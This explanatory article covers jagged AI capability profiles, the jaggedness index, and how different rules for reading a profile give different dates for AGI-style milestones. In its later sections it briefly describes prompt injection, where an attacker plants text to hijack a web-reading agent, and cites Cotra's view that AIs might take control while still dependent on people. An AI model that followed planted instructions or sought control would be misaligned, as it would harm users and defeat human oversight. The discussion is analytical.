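# Jagged AI capability profiles and single-threshold milestones

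## What jagged capabilities and single-threshold milestones are

Artificial intelligence systems do some tasks far better than any person and fail at others that people find no harder. Researchers call this jaggedness. It makes it harder to say when AI will reach "human level" or be able to take over a person's job. A system can pass the human standard on one task long before it does on another, so different definitions of the milestone give different dates.

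Two results from Anthropic's Claude models in the autumn of 2026 illustrate the gap. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it "working with Claude", according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published on 26 October, describes a more ordinary task. The research group Epoch AI, where the three work, gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples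 of its house style and asked for a new graphic. The model produced a chart too cluttered to be useful, while a staff designer with the same brief drew a clean, simple one.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a comparison by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes between Alpöge's months of expert-guided work on the proof and the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Human guidance mattered to this proof, but new mathematics no longer always needs it. Proving a theorem in Lean, unlike designing a good chart, is a verifiable task, meaning that a person or program can check the result quickly and automatically. Many researchers think this difference explains much of the unevenness in AI capabilities.

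### Profiles, totals and the human yardstick

A capability profile is a system's separate scores on a list of abilities or tasks. An overall score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, can hide differences between those abilities. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics alone, but it scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The software engineering scores were therefore a better guide than the overall scores for choosing between the two for programming. A high overall score also doesn't guarantee ordinary competence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top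 of the index, met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), considers several lists of abilities that could be used to profile an AI system. Psychologists sort human cognition into roughly ten to twenty broad abilities, such as memory and reasoning. Labour agencies keep much longer lists, such as an American one of 232 work activities and a European one of about 14,000 skills. A long list is hard to read, but a short one can hide a spike or dip within a broad category, so the choice of list affects how jagged a system looks.

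The other ingredient is a human baseline. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", and the reason is that people are uneven too. Almost everyone recognises faces easily and multiplies large numbers badly. A machine with the same strengths and weaknesses would strike nobody as odd, and on their definition it counts as smooth. To measure departures from the human pattern, they first convert each of the model's scores into a distance from the human average:

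*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the model's score on a task, *μ* is the average human score and *σ* is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores vary. They cut off values of *z* beyond a limit, for example 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is then the standard deviation of the *z*-scores across all *N* tasks on the list, where *z̄* is their mean:

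*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² ]

Morris and colleagues work through an example with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two tests. On the AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong school students, the model scored 13.2 against an average of 6.24 among people who take it, or 1.99 standard deviations above average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, or 1.02 standard deviations below average. Together, these results give an index of 1.50.

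Under the formula, a system has zero jaggedness if it is equally far above people on everything or equally far below them on everything. Jaggedness measures only how uneven a system's capabilities are relative to people's, not how capable it is overall.

A model can look smoother on the index simply because its scores have reached the top of the scale, which matters for any claim that AI is evening out. The index falls to 0.91 for the later Gemini 3 Pro, mostly because the model got much better at the puzzles. But the AIME stops at 15 points, and Gemini 3 Pro already had 14.25, so its mathematical spike had almost no room left to grow. The cut-off at 3 has a similar effect, because it gives a proof of the Riemann hypothesis no more credit than a place near the 99.9th percentile of human test-takers. Morris and colleagues present the figures as an illustration of the method, and two tests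 could not establish a trend.

### From Moravec to the jagged frontier

People noticed that AI capabilities were uneven long before anyone called them "jagged". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could do reasoning tasks that people regard as difficult but struggled with perception and movement, which small children master. High-level reasoning turned out to need far less computation than low-level perception. This is known as Moravec's paradox, and for a long time it gave people a useful rule of thumb that machines are better at calculating and humans are better at seeing.

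Language models did not fit the rule. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, handled complex language tasks well from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, as Morris and colleagues note. Whether a task required reasoning or perception no longer neatly predicted how hard it would be for a machine, and it was difficult to say what did.

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors named the limit of what AI can do the "jagged frontier", in a study of management consultants whose work improved with AI on some tasks and suffered on another that looked no harder. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship and one of the co-authors, recalls in *The Shape of AI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that they wanted a term for abilities that match human intuitions about difficulty so poorly. If you draw a line through tasks that seem about equally difficult to a person,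 the limit of what AI can do zigzags across it, with some of the tasks well inside the limit and others well outside. Mollick's newsletter spread the phrase, and so did the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, according to *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk by Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Mollick has since applied the word "jagged" to the AGI milestone itself. In April 2025, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, he suggested that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were "a form of 'Jagged AGI'", superhuman in many areas and unreliable in others. He used the label again in November 2026 in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), where he judged Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" AGI, with weaknesses more in taste and judgment than in simple errors. When he asked it to turn a famously demanding literature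 course into something enjoyable, its first attempt was accurate but joyless, and it did not notice the problem until he pointed it out. The label describes an uneven capability profile well, but it cannot date a milestone, because it covers both the models of April 2025 and the far stronger ones of November 2026.

### Milestones with a single line

A single-threshold milestone is an event defined by the crossing of one line. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. AGI has no agreed exact definition, and the main milestones in current use have different thresholds.

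- OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI is a ladder of such lines, with rungs that include Emerging, Competent and Expert, and a system's general level of ability decides which rung it has reached.
- A drop-in remote worker is an AI that can take over the whole job of a person who works by computer, without the employer reorganising the work.
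- The Automated Coder (AC) is a milestone of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), from the same group, arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), also theirs, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

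The differences between these definitions would matter less if AI were smooth. A system that had the same *z*-score on every task and improved evenly would pass the human average on all of them on the same day, so "the date of human-level AI" would have one clear meaning. It would reach a higher standard, such as that of top experts, later, but again on every task at once. A jagged system has many crossing dates, each being the date at which AI reaches the chosen human standard on one task or ability, and someone has to decide which of them counts.

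One natural candidate for the threshold is the capability floor, the level a system reaches on its weakest relevant abilities. Morris and colleagues favour treating AGI as such a floor, with spikes of greater ability above it. But they warn that highly jagged systems could transform parts of society long before their floor reaches the AGI level, because a system needs only the right spikes to take over a particular kind of work. This weakens the case for watching the floor alone. They also doubt that spikes matter much when the floor is very low, since even brilliant mathematics is of limited use to a system with almost no memory or ability to plan. People care about the milestone mainly because they expect it to bring large consequences, and on this account some of those may come well before it.

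A task-fraction model tracks the fraction of tasks that AI can do and derives economic or research effects from it, without assuming a single arrival date. For example, it might estimate what share of a researcher's tasks AI can do this year and how much faster research goes as a result. That increase in speed is a form of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. Uplift is often limited by a bottleneck task, one that AI cannot yet do and that holds back the output of the whole process. One Useful Thing describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with suitable support, reproduced and updated twelve systematic reviews of medical research in two days, work that would have taken people about twelve years of labour. The process still needed a human expert because the AI could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. If AI does 90% of a job instantly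 and the other tenth takes as long as before, the job goes ten times faster, and further improvement on the 90% will not make it any faster. In a task-fraction model, this is a tenfold speedup, even though the AI has not met the threshold of replacing the worker.

### Why a smooth picture seemed safe

A single scale of ability describes people fairly well. A teenager who can write a good school essay can also count, follow a story and find the way home, because children usually learn easier skills before harder ones. "High-school level" is therefore a useful summary of many abilities.

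Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this ladder to machines in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 series of essays on the future of AI. His chart, which Toner calls the epitome of an "anti-jagged view", shows the computing power behind AI models rising over time, with human equivalents up the right-hand side. It places GPT-2 level with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 with a smart high-schooler. The line then continues in a straight line to an automated AI researcher or engineer, followed by a question mark.

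Toner's own example shows why no single level on a scale from preschool to research describes a system with uneven abilities. In 2024 the best models answered about half the questions correctly on GPQA, a PhD-level test, but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Toner thought her three-year-old could probably do this within a year, if not already.

The chart had some basis, however, because aggregate measures such as the ECI do rise steadily. Another such measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. Measures like these combine thousands of uneven results into one rising line, and it is tempting to extend that line to a recognisably human level.

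A better argument for the smooth picture is that AI is jagged, but that this won't matter for long. Mollick discusses a version by the writer Tomas Pueyo, in which human ability stays roughly constant while AI ability grows so fast that AI will soon surpass everyone even at the tasks it is relatively bad at. Toner describes a related hope that AI will fix its own remaining weaknesses once it can automate AI research. On either view, the dates when AI passes people at different tasks are at most a little apart, and a forecaster loses almost nothing by treating them as one. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, but she objects to skipping to that end point, because the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, could determine who gains power and who can manage the change. She suspects that much of the economy will have changed radically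 before a true drop-in remote worker exists.

Much of this disagreement is about how far apart the crossing dates are, a question evidence can help answer. The further apart they are, the less precisely a milestone can be dated. Does that imprecision give forecasters good reason to prefer task-fraction models to models with a single arrival? And is the profile becoming more even as AI improves, so that the problem will shrink by itself?

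## Conceptual analysis of how one uneven profile yields many dates

To date a milestone, a forecaster has to choose a rule that turns a whole capability profile into a yes or a no, even when the spread of crossing dates is known. Two forecasters could agree on every score AI systems will get over the next twenty years and still date "human-level AI" ten years apart because they use different rules.

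### Five rules for reading a profile

The loosest rule is met when a system reaches the human standard on any one task. Nobody uses it for AGI now, but people once treated chess roughly this way because they believed a machine would have to think to play well.

An averaging rule compares a system's overall score with that of people. OpenAI has described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", one of several definitions Toner collects in an essay on the term. That wording seems to require some kind of average, as does any attempt to judge human level from a single index such as the ECI.

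A fraction rule requires a system to meet the human standard on a set share of tasks. OpenAI's better-known definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", has this form. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and proposed that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

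Under the strictest rule, a system must succeed at every task. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can". Only the capability floor matters under this rule, because a system meets the milestone only once its weakest ability is good enough.

The AI Futures Project defines its Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher milestones by whether a company would rather have the AI without the people or the people without the AI. This doesn't require counting tasks, because the company cares only about how much good work it would get in each case.

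Only two of these rules let strengths make up for weaknesses. An averaging rule does so fully, because a point gained in mathematics, where the system may already be superhuman, counts as much as a point gained where it fails. A rule based on an employer's preference does so partly, depending on how the tasks in the job depend on one another. The other rules only count passes, so a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis gets the same credit for mathematics as one that barely reaches the human standard. A fraction rule allows some failures, but far exceeding the standard elsewhere does not increase the number allowed.

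### One invented profile and its dates

Suppose a job requires five abilities, and a person doing it spends equal time on each. An AI's score on each ability is its speed relative to a competent worker's, measured in doublings, so 0 is human speed, +1 is twice as fast and −1 is half as fast. Suppose too that every score rises by one point a year. The numbers below are invented.

| Ability | Score at the start of 2026 | Crossing date |
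|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +3 | 2023 |
| Programming | +1 | 2025 |
| Writing reports | −1 | 2027 |
| Learning on the job | −4 | 2030 |
| Interpreting images | −9 | 2035 |

Each rule picks a different date out of this one profile.

| Rule | Date | Can strengths offset weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one ability | 2023 | No |
| Three of the five | 2027 | No |
| Average of the five | 2028 | Fully |
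| Four of the five | 2030 | No |
| Employer prefers AI alone | Late 2032 | Partly |
| All five | 2035 | No |

Most of these dates come directly from the list of crossing dates. The average score reaches zero in 2028, the mean of the five crossing dates, because every score rises at the same rate.

The employer's date takes a short calculation. Let *c*ᵢ be the crossing date for ability *i* and *t* the current date. The time the AI needs for the whole job, as a multiple of the time a person needs, is

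*T* = (1/5) Σ 2^(*c*ᵢ − *t*)

The employer is indifferent when *T* equals 1, around September 2032. The AI is then still almost five times slower than a person at interpreting images, which takes up about 96% of its working time. It makes up the lost time by doing everything else very quickly.

That date depends heavily on how the job is organised. If the employer could drop the images from the job, the AI would draw level in early 2028, more than four years sooner. If the AI failed at its weak tasks instead of doing them slowly, speed elsewhere would not help, and the employer would have to wait until 2035, as under the strictest rule. Where copies are cheap, a company can also make up for slowness by running a thousand systems side by side, but this does not help if they all fail.

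The dates also depend on which human is used as the standard. If a top expert works four times as fast as the competent worker in the example, using the expert instead makes every date two years later.

### Longer lists and later dates

Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of tasks, far more than the five abilities here. A longer list makes the strictest rule harder to meet, even if the AI stays the same.

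If the tasks' crossing dates are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 years, the expected date of the last crossing is the mean date plus 2 years times the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, where *n* is the number of tasks. That maximum is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The lists below include an American list of 232 work activities and a European list of about 14,000 skills.

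| Number of tasks on the list | Expected wait from the mean crossing date to the last |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years |
| 100 | 5.0 years |
| 232 | 5.6 years |
| 1,000 | 6.5 years |
| 14,000 | 7.9 years |

Choosing the European list over the American one would therefore delay an "all tasks" milestone by more than two years. Under the "any task" rule, the date gets earlier by the same amounts as the list grows. With 100 tasks, the first and last crossings are about ten years apart.

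The date given by a fraction rule hardly depends on the length of the list. On any long list with the same spread, AI reaches the human standard on half the tasks at the mean date and on 90% of them about 2.6 years later, whether the list has 1,000 entries or 14,000. Going from 90% to 99% takes another 2.1 years. This gives definitions based on "most" tasks an advantage over those based on "all" tasks. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI milestone uses "virtually all", which could mean a wide range of fractions between the two.

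The assumption of independence may overstate the delay. If a list of 1,000 tasks consists of 100 distinct tasks, each written in ten slightly different ways, the near-copies cross together and the expected wait is 5.0 years instead of 6.5. The bell curve understates the delay, because it makes extreme stragglers very rare. If AI never learned to do one task on the list, the "all tasks" milestone would never arrive, even if it learned the other 999.

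### Gaps in ability and gaps in years

A very uneven profile does not have to produce widely scattered dates. If two abilities improve at the same steady rate, then

gap in years = gap in ability / ability gained per year

If one of a system's abilities trails the others by 30 points on the ECI scale and all of them improve by 15 points a year, the weaker ability reaches any given level 2 years after the others. At 29 points a year, the delay is about 1 year. The system is equally jagged in both cases, but faster improvement roughly halves the time between its crossing dates. Growth in the index has sped up, as the section on real work describes.

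The same is true of the invented profile. If the pace had doubled at the start of 2026, the AI would match people at interpreting images in mid-2030 instead of 2035, and at learning on the job in 2028 instead of 2030. Its best and worst scores would still be 12 points apart. Pueyo's argument that AI will soon surpass people even at its weak points relies on this arithmetic and does not require AI's abilities to become more even.

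Fast progress brings the crossing dates closer together only if the weakest abilities also improve quickly. An ability that is 30 points below the human standard and gains 5 points a year will take six years to reach it, however fast the other abilities improve. An overall index could rise entirely because of abilities that are already strong, in which case the last crossing date would not move. Forecasters who expect fast progress to bunch the dates therefore need evidence of how fast the weakest abilities improve, which an average does not show.

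### Disputes over whether AGI has arrived

Many public arguments about AGI are about the rule for deciding when it has been achieved, though they often look like arguments about what AI can do. Toner points out that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was still a decade or more away.

She explains this by describing AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at the centre. When people coined the term in the early 2000s, they wanted to contrast general systems with the "narrow" ones of the day, which did one thing each, such as filtering spam. Everything in the cloud was then so far away that the differences between definitions didn't matter in practice. Today's systems are inside the cloud. They meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the term no longer indicates a clear direction.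 She attributes this to jaggedness, which causes AI to meet different definitions at different times.

This is convincing for definitions that differ only in their rule, but the definitions on Toner's list differ in other ways too. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel ask for a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". A system with a perfectly even profile might match people at every task for years before anyone agreed that it had feelings. One of Toner's readers offered another explanation in a comment, that some people bend the definition because they want to announce that they have met it.

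*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, is the best-known academic claim that human-level AI has arrived. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, Chen and his co-authors reject the idea of one decisive test and look at a series of increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, as people do when they judge one another's intelligence. The lowest tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and his co-authors hold that the leading language models already meet the first two tiers, and that general intelligence does not require the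 third, since very few people would meet it.

Of the five rules, this is a fraction rule with a fairly modest fraction. A system has to do well in several fields, and failure in others doesn't count much against it. That is a reasonable use of "general intelligence", because people apply the term to one another in the same way. But meeting this standard is weak evidence that the system could hold down a job, where one persistent failure may disqualify it. A critic in *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that the comment starts with general intelligence and then slips into talking about AGI. Readers who associate AGI with replacing workers will take the second claim to be much bigger than the first.

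Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, a blog post prompted by the *Nature* comment, avoids the slip by changing the name. The post argues that "jagged" general intelligence has arrived, meaning expert-level competence across many cognitive tasks, judged by what the system does rather than what it is. It holds that AGI without the adjective has not arrived yet but is not far off.

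In November, Mollick judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI or "Jagged AGI", which shows how much a verdict depends on the rule even when one person examines one model. For that post, he defined AGI as an AI as good as "most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. He admits that this leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. He then told the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

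The same performance can pass one test and fail another. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students at the end of a semester, so it meets his definition as a piece of planning. He stopped the experiment before the model could run the business, partly because the infrastructure it needed did not exist yet, and he concluded that AI was probably "not there yet" if AGI means running a business independently. He thought he could make a real attempt at it with a few hours of human work a week to fill the gaps.

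He says "almost" because he finds that AI falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, so the unevenness lies within tasks as well as between them. Whether the model has passed "most tasks" then depends on how finely someone divides them. The model might pass "create a course website" but fail "create a course website, notice that it is dull and fix it". A fraction rule therefore cannot avoid the problem of the long list, because the boundary between what the model can and cannot do falls inside the tasks being counted.

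In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." As AGI Society observes, neither man named a definition or a test. Astra had just done extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal for itself, using fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. Yet ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, declined to call Astra AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, the Australian Computer Society, that the benchmark measures "a very specific part of AGI" and that there will probably never be a single test.

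Two details from the Astra case make crossing dates harder to determine than the invented example suggests. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, so whether it reached a given standard could depend on the set-up. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports that some independent researchers attributed its record scores largely to heavy prompt optimisation.

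Over the same days, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what another did. If a forecaster combines the best result from any system on each task, the combined profile has a higher floor than any real system's. Its milestone dates are then too early for anyone who wants one AI to do the whole job, though they may be about right for a company that can send each task to a different model.

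### People are uneven too

When someone points to AI's weaknesses, those who believe AGI is already here can fairly reply that people's abilities are jagged too. People still consider a physicist intelligent even if she can't draw or, in Duraisamy's example, hasn't made a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize.

The reply works against the strictest rule when that rule uses the average person as its standard. If a list has ten abilities and each person's strengths are independent of one another, the chance that someone is above average on all ten is 1 in 1,024. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real figure is higher, but most people would still fail, which makes the rule a bad test of general intelligence.

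Morris and colleagues already allow for human unevenness by measuring jaggedness against the human pattern, which answers the objection as far as measurement goes. For milestones about work, human unevenness also matters less because employers have built jobs around human strengths and hire people who suit those jobs. Colleagues also have different weaknesses and cover for one another. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so adding copies does not fill the gaps as adding colleagues does. Human unevenness therefore weakens the argument that today's AI lacks general intelligence, but does much less to show that AI can replace a workforce.

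### Keeping a floor, or choosing another milestone

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind favour defining AGI by a minimum level of ability, which would repair the idea of a single threshold instead of replacing it. They expect reaching that minimum to be an early sign that much greater ability may appear in some areas, even while others lag behind.

Judging generality by a floor is attractive because it keeps spikes, which get most of the attention, from deciding the question. But it isn't quite clear what the floor is. If it is the level of the weakest ability, this approach has all the problems of long lists. If valleys can lie below it, as the phrase about lagging valleys suggests, the approach is closer to a demanding fraction rule, and someone has to specify how many valleys a general system may have.

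A short, fixed list would help. In March 2026 another Google DeepMind paper sorted cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition, and proposed testing AI on all of them (Fortune, 2026). On the earlier assumptions, the last of ten faculties would reach the human standard about 3 years after the mean, compared with nearly 8 years for the last of the 14,000 European skills. But each faculty is itself an average over many tasks, and an average can hide a serious failure.

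Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, tries to avoid the term AGI and instead proposes a milestone she calls a "self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At the start of 2026, she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

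Her milestone is an "every task" rule, but it doesn't require a list of tasks, because the ones that count are those the AIs need to survive. They would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, make chips and keep inventing substitutes as materials ran out. They could fail at any other task, and a clever workaround would count as much as the usual method. Dividing the tasks more finely makes no difference, because the milestone depends only on whether the AIs could survive.

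The milestone also depends on deployment, since AIs that could run a power station do not count until they have the robots to do it. Cotra regards this as an advantage. She expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of having the ability, and anyone who disagrees is disagreeing with her about the future rather than about a definition. She accepts that there will probably be an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody knows whether AI could manage without them. This leaves a range of possible dates because people would not know exactly when the event happened, but they would not have to choose which of many events to count.

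The milestone cannot give early warning. Cotra herself says that AIs might take control while they still depend on people for physical work, and that safety measures shouldn't wait for self-sufficiency. Toner lists self-sufficient AI as one of several replacements for AGI, alongside fully automated AI research and AI as adaptable as people, and matches each to a consequence. Fully automated research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and human-like adaptability could cause massive and permanent job losses. On this approach, people would first decide which consequence they care about, then ask what AI would need to be able to do to cause it.

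### A video game as the last criterion

The forecasting site Metaculus applies an "every task" rule to only four tasks in a question that asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system has to pass a form of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns in tricky sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to play the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with limited practice.

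In February 2026, Mollick judged that AI had met the first three requirements and that only the video game was left, according to Blockchain News. The question was still open in June, when the median forecast on Metaculus was 23 June 2028. If Mollick was right, forecasters in June expected one old video game to delay "weakly general AI" for another two years. A later Metaculus forecast in 2026 put the median at 3 September 2027.

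They may not have doubted that AI could learn the game. The wording requires somebody to run the test and announce the result, and few laboratories have much reason to do so for a game that researchers have largely abandoned. A leftover criterion that delays a milestone reflects jaggedness if the delay occurs because AI is bad at it, but not if it occurs because nobody is interested in it any more.

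The site's companion question, on "general AI", had a median of 8 November 2030, a little over three years after the weaker version. It has several stricter criteria, including the physical skill to assemble a complicated model car. Another group of forecasters on the site expected superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI, or around January 2030. Together, the medians imply that an AI far beyond human intelligence would arrive about ten months before one that meets the criteria for "general". The groups differ in size, 357 people against about 1,900, so no single forecaster necessarily holds both views. An "every task" rule makes this result possible, because a system could far exceed human intelligence and still lack the required physical skill.

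### When the question changes the date

The largest known gap between two such forecasts probably has little to do with jaggedness. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which asked researchers about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both milestones depend on what is feasible, not on whether employers have adopted the machines.

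Wesney (2026) reports in *Futures of Intelligence* that a forecast based on answers from 1,714 researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date for full automation of labor was 2116, 69 years later.

An uneven profile cannot easily explain the gap between the two dates. Both definitions use the strictest rule. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. The two dates should therefore be close together, however jagged AI's capabilities are before then.

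The way the survey asked the questions is a better explanation. Different groups of respondents answered them. Those asked about occupations had first considered several particular jobs and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they came to the general question with a hard case in mind. "Every task" is more abstract, and a reader may picture typical tasks and forget those that would be automated last. If so, the occupations group was thinking about AI's weakest capabilities, and the tasks group about something closer to the average. The answer format also mattered, as respondents who gave a probability for a fixed year tended to imply later dates than those who gave a year for a fixed probability.

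The survey is old by the standards of the field, and its dates deserve little weight now. Wesney cites a later analysis that found that both AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks between 2022 and 2025. The 69-year gap is still a useful warning about comparing forecasts for differently worded milestones. The difference between two such forecasts shows how far apart people expect the crossing dates to be only if the same people answer both questions and are shown the same hard cases.

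## Theories of why abilities are uneven and whether they will stay so

How long the crossing dates stay far apart depends on why AI abilities are uneven. If a model does badly at a task only because nobody has trained it on that task, a company might fix the weakness within months. A weakness could last much longer if fixing it requires data that nobody has or a setting that nobody can reproduce.

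### Tasks that a computer can mark

The most common explanation starts with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Scoring is easy to automate in mathematics and programming, because Lean can check a proof and a set of tests can check a program. Toner attributes the rapid progress in both fields to this. She contrasts them with arranging summer camps for two or three children, which means juggling dates, reviews and where their friends are going. The task takes no great intellect, but it is hard to write a program that would score the result. Business strategy is even harder to score, because the outcome may take years to appear.

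Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may make a model more jagged. They think more or different pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general data, may make the model less jagged. They present both as hypotheses and have not measured either effect.

The ease of checking answers can't fully explain why AI abilities are uneven. The best models of 2024 struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice, even though a program could generate endless such puzzles and grade the answers instantly. Companies can easily train models for checkable tasks, but they still have to think it worth the trouble.

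### Context, opponents and physical work

Even when a model has the relevant skill, obstacles remain, such as context that nobody can put into a prompt. A programmer can give a model an entire codebase, because it is already text. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research finances at Georgetown. The colleague uses several awkward web portals, some of the written guidance is out of date, and she has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to phone or email them. Toner suspects that an AI system built to handle all this would have little use anywhere else.

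Opponents are another obstacle. An agent that reads the open web may encounter a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Armed forces have enemies with strong reasons to try such attacks. A scientist who uses AI for research usually has no such opponent, so the same model can be good enough for a laboratory and too risky for a job that exposes it to strangers.

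The harm that mistakes can do has a similar effect, which Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* In 2025, Narayanan found that AI tools for writing research reports were more useful than agents that shopped online. A poor report does little harm until somebody acts on it, but a shopping agent spends real money.

Finally, work that looks purely mental may depend on physical experience. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his own equipment and rebuilds them when they don't quite work. A senior scientist could advise him by video call, so that advice counts as a "cognitive task" on the usual definition. But the advice draws on 40 or 50 years of handling such equipment, and Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI without that experience advising him well. Some materials research suits machines much better, because existing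 robots can mix the powders or liquids and measure the results.

Most of these obstacles limit where people can use an ability that a model already has. A benchmark would not measure them, so AI could reach the human standard on a bookkeeping test years before it could take over the colleague's job.

### The sim-to-real gap

In robotics, the sim-to-real gap is the difference between the simulation a robot trains in and the world it has to work in. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) uses the idea to explain why AI has transformed programming and mathematics but not law or sales.

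Walking is easy to simulate because the floor stays the same whatever the robot does. The robotics company Figure gave a virtual robot years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to simulate, because the forces and friction between hand and hammer have to be right. If they are even slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that works only in the simulation.

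Go, programming and formal mathematics have almost no sim-to-real gap. Their rules are exact, so a program that runs correctly in training will run correctly elsewhere, and a proof that Lean accepts is likely to satisfy mathematicians too. Almost every other white-collar profession involves dealing with other people and the wider world, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt those professions in 2027 or 2028, though many people expect it to.

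This argument supports later crossing dates, but not permanent weaknesses. Where simulation fails, a robotics company can pay people to demonstrate the task or let an imperfect robot learn on the job, though both are slower and more expensive. Lee's argument applies less to some dealings with people than to others. Toner thinks AI can already build a relationship with one person by text. She expects a longer wait for AI that can manage a video call full of people with conflicting goals, or win a supplier's trust over several years.

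### Skills that training leaves out

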